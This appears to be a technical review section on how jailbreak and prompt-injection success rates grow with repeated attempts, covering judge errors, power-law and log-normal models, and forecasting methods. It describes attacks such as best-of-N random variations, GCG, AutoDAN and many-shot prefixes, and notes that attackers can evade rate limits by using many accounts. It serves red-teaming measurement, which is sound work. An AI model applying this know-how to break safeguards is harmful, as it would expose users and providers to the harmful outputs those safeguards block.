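When a judge sometimes flags harmless responses as harmful, each additional attempt raises the chance of a false success. If it wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, the restart formula gives the chance of at least one false success in N attempts as 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ. The next table applies this formula to a model that never gives a harmful answer.

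| Harmless responses wrongly flagged | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

A judge that is right 99.9% of the time on harmless responses would produce a 63% ASR after 1,000 attempts on a perfectly safe model. To keep the false ASR below 5% after 10,000 attempts, the judge could make no more than about one such error per 200,000 responses. The table probably overstates the problem in practice, because judges rarely mistake a plain refusal for a success and their errors tend to cluster on particular requests. But clustered errors would produce a slowly rising curve much like that of genuine successes, so the two cannot be distinguished by the shape of the curve.

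The successes that a large budget adds are also the most likely to be false alarms. Suppose a request has a true success rate of 0.1% per attempt and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses. About half of the flagged responses will then be false alarms, compared with about 1% for a request with a true success rate of 10%.

Hughes and colleagues reduced these errors by having their program ignore flagged responses of 50 words or fewer, those that mostly repeated the request, and those in which the model was only trying to decode the altered text. People then checked the remaining flagged responses. The program stopped trying a request once it had a response to check, so if a reader rejected that response, the request counted as a failure even though it had attempts left. This is why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flattened at large N, and the final figures for those models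 may be too low.

The choice of judge can affect the measured ASR more than the judge's error rate does. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with 100 responses per request, the ASR was 100% when judged by a list of refusal phrases, 80% by a trained classifier, and 50% by a language model following written scoring rules. The phrase list counts any answer without a stock refusal as a success, including incoherent text.

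Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels covering five attacks on four open models. On a balanced set of responses, the judges did little better than chance. They would do better on ordinary output, which includes easy refusals, because the team collected labels only for responses that another automated judge had already flagged. In one comparison, the best-of-N attack had the highest attack success rate as usually reported, but the lowest after the team multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that people agreed were harmful.

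Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several responses that the judge flags for each request instead of stopping at the first. If people would confirm only 20% of flagged responses, the probability that the model has really failed is 20% after one flag and 89% after ten independent flags. The 89% is too high if the judge makes the same mistake on every response to a request.

### Rankings that change with the number of attempts

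Feng and colleagues tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM and the random-variation attack of Hughes and colleagues. ADV-LLM had the higher success rate with one attempt per request, but the random-variation attack had overtaken it by 15 attempts.

Which of two attacks ranks higher can depend on the number of attempts allowed. Suppose a hypothetical attack A always works on 40% of requests and never on the others, so its attack success rate (ASR) is 40% however many attempts are allowed. Attack B has an independent 5% chance of success on every request at every attempt, so its ASR is 5% after one attempt, 40% after ten, 54% after 15 and over 99% after 100. A would rank far ahead of B in a benchmark that allowed one attempt and far behind it in one that allowed 100.

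Nguyen and colleagues saw a larger reversal on Vicuna 7B, another open model. One attack succeeded on 32% of requests with a single response per request, and a second succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both could use at most five responses per request, the first reached 66% and the second fell to 16%. The change also cut the second attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

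Varying the kind of attempt can also add more than repeating the same kind, as it did when AutoAttack aimed at different target classes. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested an attack in which a second model rewrites the request after each reply. They tried three sets of instructions for the second model. After three rounds on Mistral-7B, the best set succeeded on 69% of requests, and at least one of the three succeeded on 88%, though the combined figure took three times as many runs. The formula for independent attempts does not apply to this kind of attack, because each round depends on the previous reply.

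### Measurements on newer models

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports recent results from a prompt injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance, the success rate would be 38% with ten attempts, close to the measured figure, but 99% with 100. The lower measured rate at 100 suggests that some cases were much harder to break than others, as in the study by Hughes and colleagues.

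Attack success depends on the setting as well as the model. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on tasks in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. Without added safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts.

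Anthropic has since reported further progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks it as the company's most robust model at the time on an external prompt injection benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, reports that it matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Neither statement gives a success rate for a stated number of attempts, so they alone don't show whether the improvement holds at one attempt, at 200 or at both.

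## Why does average success follow something like a power law?

The restart formula gives the chance that all N attempts at one request fail as (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the per-attempt success probability. This chance should shrink very fast as N grows. If p is 1%, it is 0.004% after 1,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues measured average failure rates that fell far more slowly. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 59% of requests had produced no harmful answer after 100 attempts, and 22% had produced none after 10,000.

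In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation. Requests differ in p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, and a small share have a p so low that thousands of attempts fail. The chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts for each request, but the average over requests falls much more slowly.

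Schaeffer and colleagues checked the exponential part on two datasets. In the first, Pythia, a family of open language models, made 10,000 independent attempts at each of 128 maths problems. The second was the jailbreak data of Hughes and colleagues. The maths data are better evidence because Hughes and colleagues stopped attacking a request after its first success, and one success is little evidence about the shape of a request's curve. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge the stopping rule and think it makes only a small difference.

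### How fast curves add up to a slow one

Suppose 100 requests fall into five groups, and p in each group is one tenth of p in the group before. The table shows how many requests in each group should survive.

| Requests | p | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10% | 20.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 24 | 1% | 21.7 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
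| 4 | 0.01% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.001% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| All 100 | | 58.5 | 23.8 | 9.3 | 3.3 |

Each group disappears quickly once N is well above 1/p, but the total number of surviving requests falls by a factor of only 2.5 to 2.8 for each tenfold increase in N. This is because each group has about 40% as many requests as the one above it. After N attempts, nearly all the survivors have a p of about 1/N or less, so the total depends on how many requests have a p that low.

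The same reasoning works for a continuous spread. Let f(p) be the density of p over requests, so that the area under f between two values is the share of requests whose p lies between them. Then

1 − ASR@N = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᴺ f(p) dp

Now suppose that f(p) is close to C · pᵇ⁻¹ when p is small, for some positive constants C and b. When N is large, only requests with a small p still matter, and for them (1 − p)ᴺ is close to e⁻ᵖᴺ. Writing u for pN gives

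1 − ASR@N ≈ C · N⁻ᵇ ∫₀^∞ uᵇ⁻¹ e⁻ᵘ du = C · Γ(b) · N⁻ᵇ

That last integral is the gamma function, Γ, and does not depend on N. Averaging the exponentials therefore gives a power law, and its exponent b depends only on the density near zero. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) derived a power law of this kind for models that make repeated attempts at hard problems, and *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the short general derivation used here.

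The exponent b describes how quickly hard requests become scarce. The share of requests with a p below a small value x is proportional to xᵇ. If b is 0.4, requests with a p below 0.1% are about 40% as numerous as those below 1%. If b is 1, they are only 10% as numerous, and average success climbs much faster.

### The two theorems

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the link between the density and the curve runs in both directions. Their sufficiency theorem starts from the density. If f(p) = C · pᵇ⁻¹ near zero, apart from terms that vanish faster, then for large N

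−log(ASR@N) ~ C · Γ(b) · N⁻ᵇ

The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. Replacing 1 − ASR with −log(ASR) makes no difference in the limit, because their ratio also approaches 1 as ASR approaches 100%.

Their necessity theorem starts from the curve. If −log(ASR@N) ~ A · N⁻ᵇ for large N, then

f(p) ~ [A/Γ(b)] · pᵇ⁻¹ as p approaches 0

The power law requires that f behave smoothly near zero and that no fraction of requests has a p of exactly 0. Those requests could never succeed, so they would hold ASR below 100% however many attempts the attacker made.

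Several simple spreads show how much depends on the region near zero.

| Spread of p over requests | Share surviving N attempts, for large N | Power law? |
|---|---|---|
| The same p for every request | (1 − p)ᴺ | no |
| Uniform between 0 and c | 1/(cN) | yes, exponent 1 |
| Uniform between a and c, with a above 0 | proportional to (1 − a)ᴺ/N | no |
| Density proportional to 1/p between a and c, with a above 0 | proportional to (1 − a)ᴺ/N | no |
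| Beta distribution with parameters α and β | proportional to N⁻ᵅ | yes, exponent α |

If no request has a p below some positive value a, the curve eventually turns exponential, however many requests sit just above a.

On the jailbreak data, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted exponents from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o mini. An exponent below 1 means that the density of p rises without limit as p approaches zero, so hard requests are very common. But the theorems describe the limit as N goes to infinity, while the measurements stop at 10,000 attempts. A straight line between 100 and 10,000 attempts shows only that the distribution of p looks like a power law between about 0.01% and 1%.

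Llama 3 8B was the exception, because its −log(ASR) fell faster than any power law, although each individual request still followed an exponential curve. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack succeeded on all 159 requests within the 10,000 attempts, so the model had no tail of very hard requests to slow the average. (The 94% that Hughes and colleagues reported for this model is lower, probably because people had rejected some of the responses that the judge flagged.) The explanation is sound for those 159 requests, but a longer list might have included requests that the attack could not break.

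The mathematics doesn't explain why values of p should cluster near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers choose tasks with a wide range of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to write about a curve with an interesting shape. If either conjecture is right, the exponent depends on the list of requests as well as on the model.

### The Beta distribution and a worked example

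To turn the theory into a formula with two parameters, Feng and colleagues assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Its density is proportional to pᵅ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵝ⁻¹, so near zero it behaves like pᵅ⁻¹, and α plays the role of b. They chose it partly for convenience, as it combines neatly with counts of successes and failures. The exact result is

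1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · [Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)]

For large N, the second bracket approaches N⁻ᵅ, which gives the scaling law

1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · N⁻ᵅ

Feng and colleagues used α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. With these values, the average p is α/(α + β), or 9%, but about 30% of requests have a p below 1%, 12% below 0.1% and 5% below 0.01%. The first bracket equals 1.69. In the last row of the table, every request has the same 9% chance.

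| ASR after N attempts | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta spread, exact | 9% | 41% | 73.6% | 89.4% | 95.8% |
| Beta spread, scaling law | – | 33% | 73.2% | 89.3% | 95.8% |
| Identical requests | 9% | 61% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The two sets of requests would look the same in a test with one attempt per request. After 100 attempts per request, the attacker has broken practically all of the identical requests, but more than a quarter of the varied ones remain unbroken. Breaking 99% of the varied requests would take about 370,000 attempts at each.

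The scaling law fails at very small N, and at one attempt it even gives a negative success rate. Feng and colleagues correct for this by replacing N with N + β + (α − 1)/2, here N + 3.7, which brings the figure at ten attempts to 41%. A larger α means faster growth. With α at 0.4, each tenfold increase in N divides the number of survivors by 2.5, and with α at 0.2 it divides them by only 1.6. (One passage of their text has this the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.)

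Hughes and colleagues fitted their straight line to −log(ASR) rather than 1 − ASR. Feng and colleagues point out that the two forms agree once ASR is close to 100%, with a = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) and b = α. At lower ASR they differ noticeably. The next table gives the exponent at which each quantity falls over each tenfold increase in N in the worked example.

| Exponent between | 1 and 10 | 10 and 100 | 100 and 1,000 | 1,000 and 10,000 |
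|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(ASR) | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| 1 − ASR | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

The exponents from −log(ASR) and 1 − ASR both end near the true value of 0.4, but the one from −log(ASR) is close to it from the start, so −log(ASR) gives an almost straight line over the whole range. That may be why Hughes and colleagues' formula works so well at modest success rates. It also means that a fitted b is not necessarily the exponent of the tail. The two measured points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet give b ≈ 0.28 from −log(ASR), but 0.21 from 1 − ASR.

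### Restarts on images

The same derivation applies to random restarts on a deterministic image classifier, with the average taken over images instead of requests. The main difference is that many images have a p of exactly zero, either because they are robust or because the attack cannot reach their adversarial examples. Measured accuracy therefore falls toward a floor equal to the share of these images, which can be higher than the true robust accuracy. If the density of p among the remaining images behaves like pᵇ⁻¹ near zero, the gap between measured accuracy and the floor shrinks as R⁻ᵇ.

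The floor is hard to estimate from a few restarts. Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 baseline had accuracies of 43.4%, 42.7% and 41.7% after 10, 20 and 50 runs. These figures fit a floor of 41.3% if all the vulnerable images that survive 10 runs have a p of 4%. They fit equally well a floor of about 32% and a power law with an exponent of 0.1. The second possibility is far-fetched, since nearly 10% of the images would have to be vulnerable to the attack and yet survive 50 runs, but the three figures alone are not enough to rule it out.

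### A claimed crossover to exponential growth

If every request has some minimum chance of success, the power law must eventually give way to an exponential. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that strong attacks create such a minimum. They work with the probability that one response is safe, which is 1 − p. They assume that this probability has an upper limit e^(−μ) over all requests, and that the share of requests close to the limit follows a power law with exponent ν. From this they derive

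1 − ASR@N ~ c · Γ(ν + 1) · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN)

where c is a constant. If μ is zero, some requests come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, and the formula reduces to the power law of Schaeffer and colleagues with ν in place of b. If μ is positive, even the safest request has a p of at least 1 − e^(−μ). With μ at 0.01, that minimum is about 1%. The exponential factor is then 0.37 after 100 attempts and 0.00005 after 1,000, so it soon dominates.

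Halder and colleagues sampled many responses from Llama and OLMo models on AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, and on other benchmarks, and used another language model to judge them. They compared unaltered requests with requests modified by GCG, which appends a string of tokens chosen to make a harmful answer likely, and by AutoDAN, which automatically writes jailbreak prompts. The attack success rate (ASR) grew polynomially with the number of samples N when the attack was weak or absent, and faster when it was strong. Under attack, the plot of log(−log ASR) against log N was roughly straight for a model they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, but clearly curved for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They conclude that the shape of the curve depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

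They also built a theoretical model in which generating a response is like a random search of a landscape with many valleys, some of them unsafe. An attack tilts the landscape toward the unsafe valleys. A mild tilt leaves some requests almost perfectly safe, but a strong one gives every request at least some minimum chance of an unsafe answer. This shows how an attack could produce a positive μ. The theoretical model is much simplified, with only two kinds of token, so the evidence that real language models behave this way comes from the measured curves.

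### A drifting exponent

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both the fixed exponent and the crossover. Biroli treats refusal as a barrier that a response must cross by chance. Each request has a baseline barrier, and each random variation of the request adds to its height. The chance of crossing falls exponentially with the height, so p = e⁻ᴱ, where E is the effective barrier for that request. The main assumption is that E is normally distributed across requests, with mean μ_E and standard deviation σ_E, which makes p log-normal.

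A log-normal density falls faster than any power of p as p approaches zero. It therefore never meets the condition in the theorems, for any b, and very hard requests are scarcer than under a Beta distribution. The curve of 1 − ASR@N on logarithmic axes keeps getting steeper. When N is very large, its local exponent (the slope at one point) is approximately

(log N − μ_E)/σ_E²

Biroli's fit for the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives μ_E = 4.40 and σ_E = 1.76. The next table compares results from Biroli's fuller formula, which is also accurate at smaller N, with the Beta example above.

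| Local exponent of 1 − ASR at | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, α = 0.4 and β = 4 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Log-normal, fitted to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.50 | 0.96 | 1.51 |

To test this, Biroli attacked two Qwen models with 10,000 random variations of each of 400 AdvBench requests, and took one response per variation. Most variations added noise to the model's internal representation of the words, which requires white-box access. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of levelling off. When Biroli fitted both formulas to 100 attempts, the log-normal matched the results at up to 10,000 attempts more closely than the Beta distribution did. A smaller control experiment with the character-level changes of Hughes and colleagues supported the same general model, though with different parameters.

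These results come from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and from one main dataset. Biroli did not test commercial models. The theoretical model isn't meant to cover attacks like GCG, which improve a prompt step by step, and Biroli did not test those either.

### The crossover and the size of the test set

Biroli explains the crossover by noting that any finite list of requests has a hardest one, with per-attempt success probability p_min. After N attempts, where N is much larger than 1/p_min, the attack has already succeeded on nearly every other request, and the average failure probability over n requests is close to (1 − p_min)ᴺ/n. This is a pure exponential in N, even if the population from which the requests came has no minimum success probability.

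The five groups of requests at the start of this section follow this pattern. Between 10 and 10,000 attempts, the number of survivors falls by less than a factor of three for each tenfold increase in N. It then drops to 0.7 at 100,000 attempts and 0.0001 at a million, because no group has a p below 0.001%.

Biroli tested the idea by recomputing the measured curves on random subsets of the 400 requests. Each subset followed the overall curve until its hardest request dominated the average, and larger subsets departed from it after more attempts. For the smaller Qwen model on the full list, the crossover came at about 100 attempts, and the local exponent jumped from around 2 to around 100. This is good evidence that the size of the list caused the crossover in those data, but it does not show that the same thing happened in Halder and colleagues' experiments, which used stronger attacks.

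The judge is a third possible cause. If it flags harmless responses at a steady rate, every request's p is at least that rate, and the curve turns exponential for reasons unrelated to the model. Biroli's main judge, Granite Guardian, flagged 4.4% of responses, while a stricter judge flagged 0.3% of the same responses. In a blind check of responses from the smaller model, people agreed with only 14% of Granite's flags, against 79% of the stricter judge's. This implies that Granite's false alarms made up about 3.8% of all responses. Spread evenly over requests, they would turn the curve exponential after a few dozen attempts. With the stricter judge, the hardest requests had no successes in 10,000 attempts, and the predicted break was at about 20,000. The exponent rose under both judges, so false alarms are a less likely explanation for the drift.

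### Data that would separate the explanations

The published curves for commercial models are not enough to tell a power law from a log-normal. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the power law through the two measured points gives 62% at 1,000 attempts, and a log-normal through the same points, with σ_E of about 4.4, gives 61%. At 100,000 attempts, the power law gives 88% and the log-normal 90%. With σ_E that large, the log-normal's exponent changes so slowly that it looks constant over a few tenfold increases in N.

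More attempts on the same 159 requests would help little, because too few requests would remain unbroken. At an ASR of 96%, only six or seven are left, and chance alone could easily change that number by two or three. To measure the tail of the distribution, researchers need thousands of requests. They also need to make a fixed number of attempts at each request and record every success, so that they can estimate p for each one instead of knowing only when the first success came.

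The most direct test would be to change the number of requests, because the three explanations predict different shifts in when the curve turns exponential. If a strong attack gives every request a minimum p, as Halder and colleagues propose, the turn should stop moving once the list of requests is long enough. If p follows a Beta distribution with α = 0.4, making the list ten times as long lowers the smallest p by a factor of about 300, so the turn should come about 300 times later. Under the log-normal fitted to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, going from 40 to 400 requests should delay the turn only four- or fivefold.

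Biroli's test on subsets used random noise, so repeating it with GCG or AutoDAN prompts would bear directly on the claim of Halder and colleagues. People would need to check a sample of the flagged responses, because a judge with a steady false-alarm rate would also keep the turn in the same place however long the list became.

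## How well do small tests predict success at larger budgets?

With 100 attempts per request, an evaluator can usually forecast the attack success rate (ASR) after 1,000 attempts to within two or three percentage points. This works only if the requests, attack, model and judge stay the same. Forecasts that reach further beyond the data are less certain, and several common methods tend to underestimate the ASR. A forecast for one attack does not show how well a different attack would do.

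### Extending a straight line

Hughes and colleagues tested their straight-line forecasts by fitting a line to only the first 1,000 attempts at each request and extending it to larger budgets. For text requests, the forecast ASR at 10,000 attempts differed from the measured ASR by 4.4 percentage points on average. At 7,200 attempts, the error was 6.3 points for requests shown as images and 2.5 points for spoken requests. The overall error was 4.6 points.

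By contrast, assuming that success stops rising after 1,000 attempts would underestimate Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ASR by about 16 percentage points, based on the fitted curve. The forecasts were good for models that ended with a low ASR but consistently too low for models that ended with a high one. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, a forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high.

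The straight-line forecast does much worse with less data. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) gave each forecasting method 10,000 attempts in total, spread over 100 to 200 maths problems, programming problems or harmful requests, and compared the forecasts with the results of 10,000 attempts at each item. The straight-line forecast often predicted success rates above 100%.

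Ordinary regression assumes independent points with errors of similar size, but here every point on the curve comes from the same attempts. If a request has both successes and failures, its estimated success rate at one number of attempts determines the estimates at all the others, so extra points on the curve add no information.

A curve's slope can also change as the number of attempts grows. Suppose the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is 0.9/N + 0.1/N⁰·². It falls from 100% after one attempt to 15% after ten, and a straight line through those two points on a log-log plot predicts that 0.05% will remain after 10,000. The true share is 1.6%, about 30 times as large, because the second term shrinks much more slowly than the first.

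### Fitting the spread of difficulty

The shape of the curve at large N depends on how many requests have a per-attempt success probability, p, close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore estimate the distribution of p first and compute the curve from it:

1. Make n attempts at each request and count the successes.
2. Choose a family of distributions for p. Schaeffer and colleagues used families like the Beta distribution with an extra parameter for the largest p, because on many benchmarks no item has a p above 10%, or even 1%.
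3. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, the lowest of which runs from 0 to 1/n.
4. Count the requests whose observed success rate falls in each bin, and put those that never succeeded in the lowest one.
5. Find the parameters that make these counts most likely, then average (1 − p)ᴺ over the fitted distribution to get the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts.

Requests that never succeeded fall in the lowest bin. After 100 failures, a request's observed rate is 0%, but its true p could be 0.5% or 0.001%, which would lead to very different results over 10,000 attempts. The method only looks for a distribution that places about the right share of requests below 1%, without assigning a particular p to each request that never succeeded.

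To test the method, Schaeffer and colleagues generated artificial data with a known power-law exponent and tried to recover the exponent from small samples. The method's relative error was about a tenth of that of the straight-line fit, which needed roughly 100 to 10,000 times as much compute to match it. The effect of an error in the exponent grows with the length of the forecast. For example, if 40% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts and the true exponent is 0.3, 10% remain after 10,000. An exponent 10% too high gives a forecast of 8.8%, and one twice the true value gives 2.5%.

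The evidence from real data is weaker because nobody knows the true exponent. Schaeffer and colleagues could only check whether the two methods agreed when given all the data, and they agreed more closely for maths problems than for jailbreaks.

Kazdan and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, later found that the binned method puts too much weight on very small values of p and so underestimates success at large N. Their alternative doesn't use bins. It calculates the probability of each request's exact number of successes, averaged over a Beta distribution of p, and chooses the α and β that make all the counts together most likely. For a request with no successes in n attempts, that probability is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ.

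They also changed how attempts are allocated, giving each new attempt to the request with the fewest successes so far and, if several are tied, to one with the fewest attempts. It is of little use to distinguish a request with a 25% chance of success per attempt from one with a 75% chance, because both will almost certainly succeed within a few dozen attempts.

The two changes together gave the most accurate forecasts on the real data. For some models, the mean squared error was less than a tenth of that of the older methods. The jailbreak results again rely on the first-success data of Hughes and colleagues, so they are weaker evidence than the others.

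A simulation used 256 attempts in total on 64 problems to forecast success at 1,000 attempts per problem. The typical error was about 17 points for the binned fit and 0.4 points for the new one. But the test favoured the new fit, which assumes that p follows a Beta distribution. The simulated values of p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a Beta distribution.

### Starting from a measured point

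Feng and colleagues use the same fit without bins, but take only the exponent α from it. Their anchored estimator starts from the success rate already measured after n attempts:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

This follows from the scaling law for a Beta distribution, in which the share of unbroken requests is a constant times N^(−α). Dividing the law at N by the law at n removes the constant. Starting from a real measurement also corrects for some of the data's departures from a Beta distribution.

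One of the attacks tested, ADV-LLM, uses a trained model to write text that it appends to the request. On GPT-4.1-mini, it succeeded on 66.88% of requests within 200 attempts, and the fitted α was 0.16. The forecast for 1,000 attempts multiplies the unbroken share of 33.12% by (200/1,000)^0.16, or 0.773, which leaves 25.6% unbroken. This gives a forecast ASR of 74.4%, compared with a measured ASR of 75.2%.

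The next table forecasts success rates at 1,000 attempts using results from 100. The classifier released with HarmBench judged whether each attempt succeeded. The simple forecast assumes that each request's observed success rate is its true success probability p, so it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible to break. Jailbreak-R1 uses a reasoning model trained to write jailbreak prompts.

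| Attack and model | Fitted α | Simple forecast | Anchored forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.16 | 63.4% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| Random variations, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.37 | 77.2% | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| Jailbreak-R1, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.99 | 97.5% | 99.7% | 99.97% |
| ADV-LLM, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.44 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random variations, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 81.1% | 96.4% | 97.6% |
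| Jailbreak-R1, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 86.5% | 96.4% | 98.7% |

Feng and colleagues repeated all six tests with a second judge. Over the 12 results, the average error was 1.66 points for the anchored forecast and 12.04 for the simple one. (They report 1.25 in their introduction, but the individual errors average 1.66.) The largest anchored error was 6.05 points, for random variations on GPT-4.1-mini under the second judge. The anchored forecast was too low in nine of the 12 cases, a tendency they acknowledge.

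The Beta distribution passed the statistical check in nine of the 12 cases. In the other three, too many requests had success rates near 0% or 100%. Dividing the attempts differently among requests had little effect on accuracy. With about 8,000 attempts, the average error was 2.27 points for 40 requests with 200 attempts each and 2.15 points for 159 requests with 50 each.

The same formula, solved for N, estimates how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen ASR. Feng and colleagues tested this for a target of 95%, starting from 200 attempts. Their forecasts were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These were easy cases, since the true number was never more than 2.4 times the number already tested and α was at least 0.64. For ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini, with an α of 0.16, the formula gives about 27 million attempts per request. Lowering α to 0.15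 raises that to 60 million. The forecast is too sensitive to α to be useful as a number, but it does show that 95% is far out of reach for this attack.

### A hundredfold extrapolation

Biroli used a five-parameter model to forecast the share of requests that would remain unbroken after 10,000 random variations of each, based on the results of the first 100. Two parameters are the mean and spread of the requests' baseline resistance, two describe their susceptibility to random variations, and the fifth is the correlation between resistance and susceptibility. On both Qwen models, the forecast share was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.6 and 1.9 for the Beta fit. A power law did worse than Biroli's model under every judge, with typical errors between factors of 1.4 and 20.

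The exponent drifts upward in Biroli's data, so formulas that kept it fixed and were fitted to the first 100 attempts predicted too many survivors. The same drift may explain why the attack success forecasts of Hughes et al. and Feng et al. were often too low.

But Biroli's test was large. The fit used 300 responses to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 responses per request, three times as many as the attack it predicted. The result is good evidence that the curve keeps the predicted shape up to 10,000 variations, but weaker evidence that a small test would be enough to find that shape.

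Biroli also fitted the model to half of the 400 requests and predicted the results for the other half. Under the stricter judging rules, the predictions were typically off by a factor of at most 1.2. On the smaller Qwen model with the more lenient judge, they were typically off by a factor of almost 3, because one or two very hard requests largely determined the results for each half.

Companies need forecasts for far more than 10,000 attempts. Kazdan and colleagues note that they cannot test such forecasts with their data or measure per-attempt success probabilities below about 0.01%.

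### Rare failures among many prompts

A provider may also want to know whether any of a million different prompts will produce a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated this from the most dangerous prompts in a small sample. Even if no prompt in the sample produces a harmful answer, some are more likely to do so than others, and the highest probability tends to grow predictably with the number of prompts.

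Jones and colleagues assume that −log p for the most dangerous prompts falls as a power law in the number of prompts. Suppose the top 1% of prompts have a p of at least 0.01% and the top 0.1% have a p of at least 0.1%. Then a tenfold increase in prompts lowers −log p by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Two more tenfold increases lower it to 3.9, so the most dangerous prompt in 100,000 should have a p of about 2%. They fitted the power law to the ten highest values in each sample, so the forecast is sensitive to which prompts happen to be sampled.

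One paper tests a forecasting method on prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Most of the tests use the probability that the model would write a specific harmful sentence in response to a prompt, which can be calculated without sampling responses. The method uses these probabilities for 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

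The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Its average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been much larger than that. An alternative that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts, instead of using only the most dangerous ones, had an average error of about 250-fold and was too low 72% of the time.

In a smaller test, researchers sampled real responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word from the instructions. Forecasts of whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time were right in 75% of cases.

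### Where the forecasts stop applying

All these methods assume that the larger attack draws its attempts in the same way as the small test. Feng and colleagues stress that α and β describe one list of requests under one combination of attack, model and judge. A different list can have a different distribution of p. When Biroli tested HarmBench requests with the more lenient judge, the typical p ranged from about 2% to 7% across categories of harm, though with stricter labels the categories did not clearly differ.

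Forecasts are too high when the attack can never break some of the requests. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a list in which p was 30% for half the requests and zero for the rest. Success levels off at 50%, but with few attempts per request their method could not tell impossible requests from hard ones and predicted a higher rate. Feng and colleagues offer a version of their formula with an extra parameter for the share of unbreakable requests. That share is hard to estimate for the same reason, since a run of failures only puts an upper limit on p and cannot show that it is zero.

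A small change to the attack can also invalidate a forecast. When Biroli doubled the strength of the random noise on the smaller Qwen model, the median p rose from 0.1% to 4.5%. The power law for random variations on Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives an ASR of 51% after 274 attempts, but Hughes and colleagues reached 74% by adding another jailbreak, a long prefix of example conversations in which an assistant complied with harmful requests. That prefix had succeeded on only 6.3% of requests by itself.

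The formulas also assume independent attempts with a fixed p, which excludes attackers who learn from refusals. Suppose p is 0.1% on the first attempt, and each refusal teaches the attacker enough to raise it by 0.1 percentage points. The chance of success within 100 attempts is then 99.5%, compared with 9.5% if p stays fixed. A small test with random attempts would measure only the fixed p.

A forecast for a large budget can overstate the risk if the provider blocks repeated attempts. If it stopped every attacker after 100 attempts, the relevant figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be the 41% success rate measured at that point, and even a correct forecast of 78% for 10,000 attempts would be too high. Attackers who spread their attempts over many accounts could still get past the limit.

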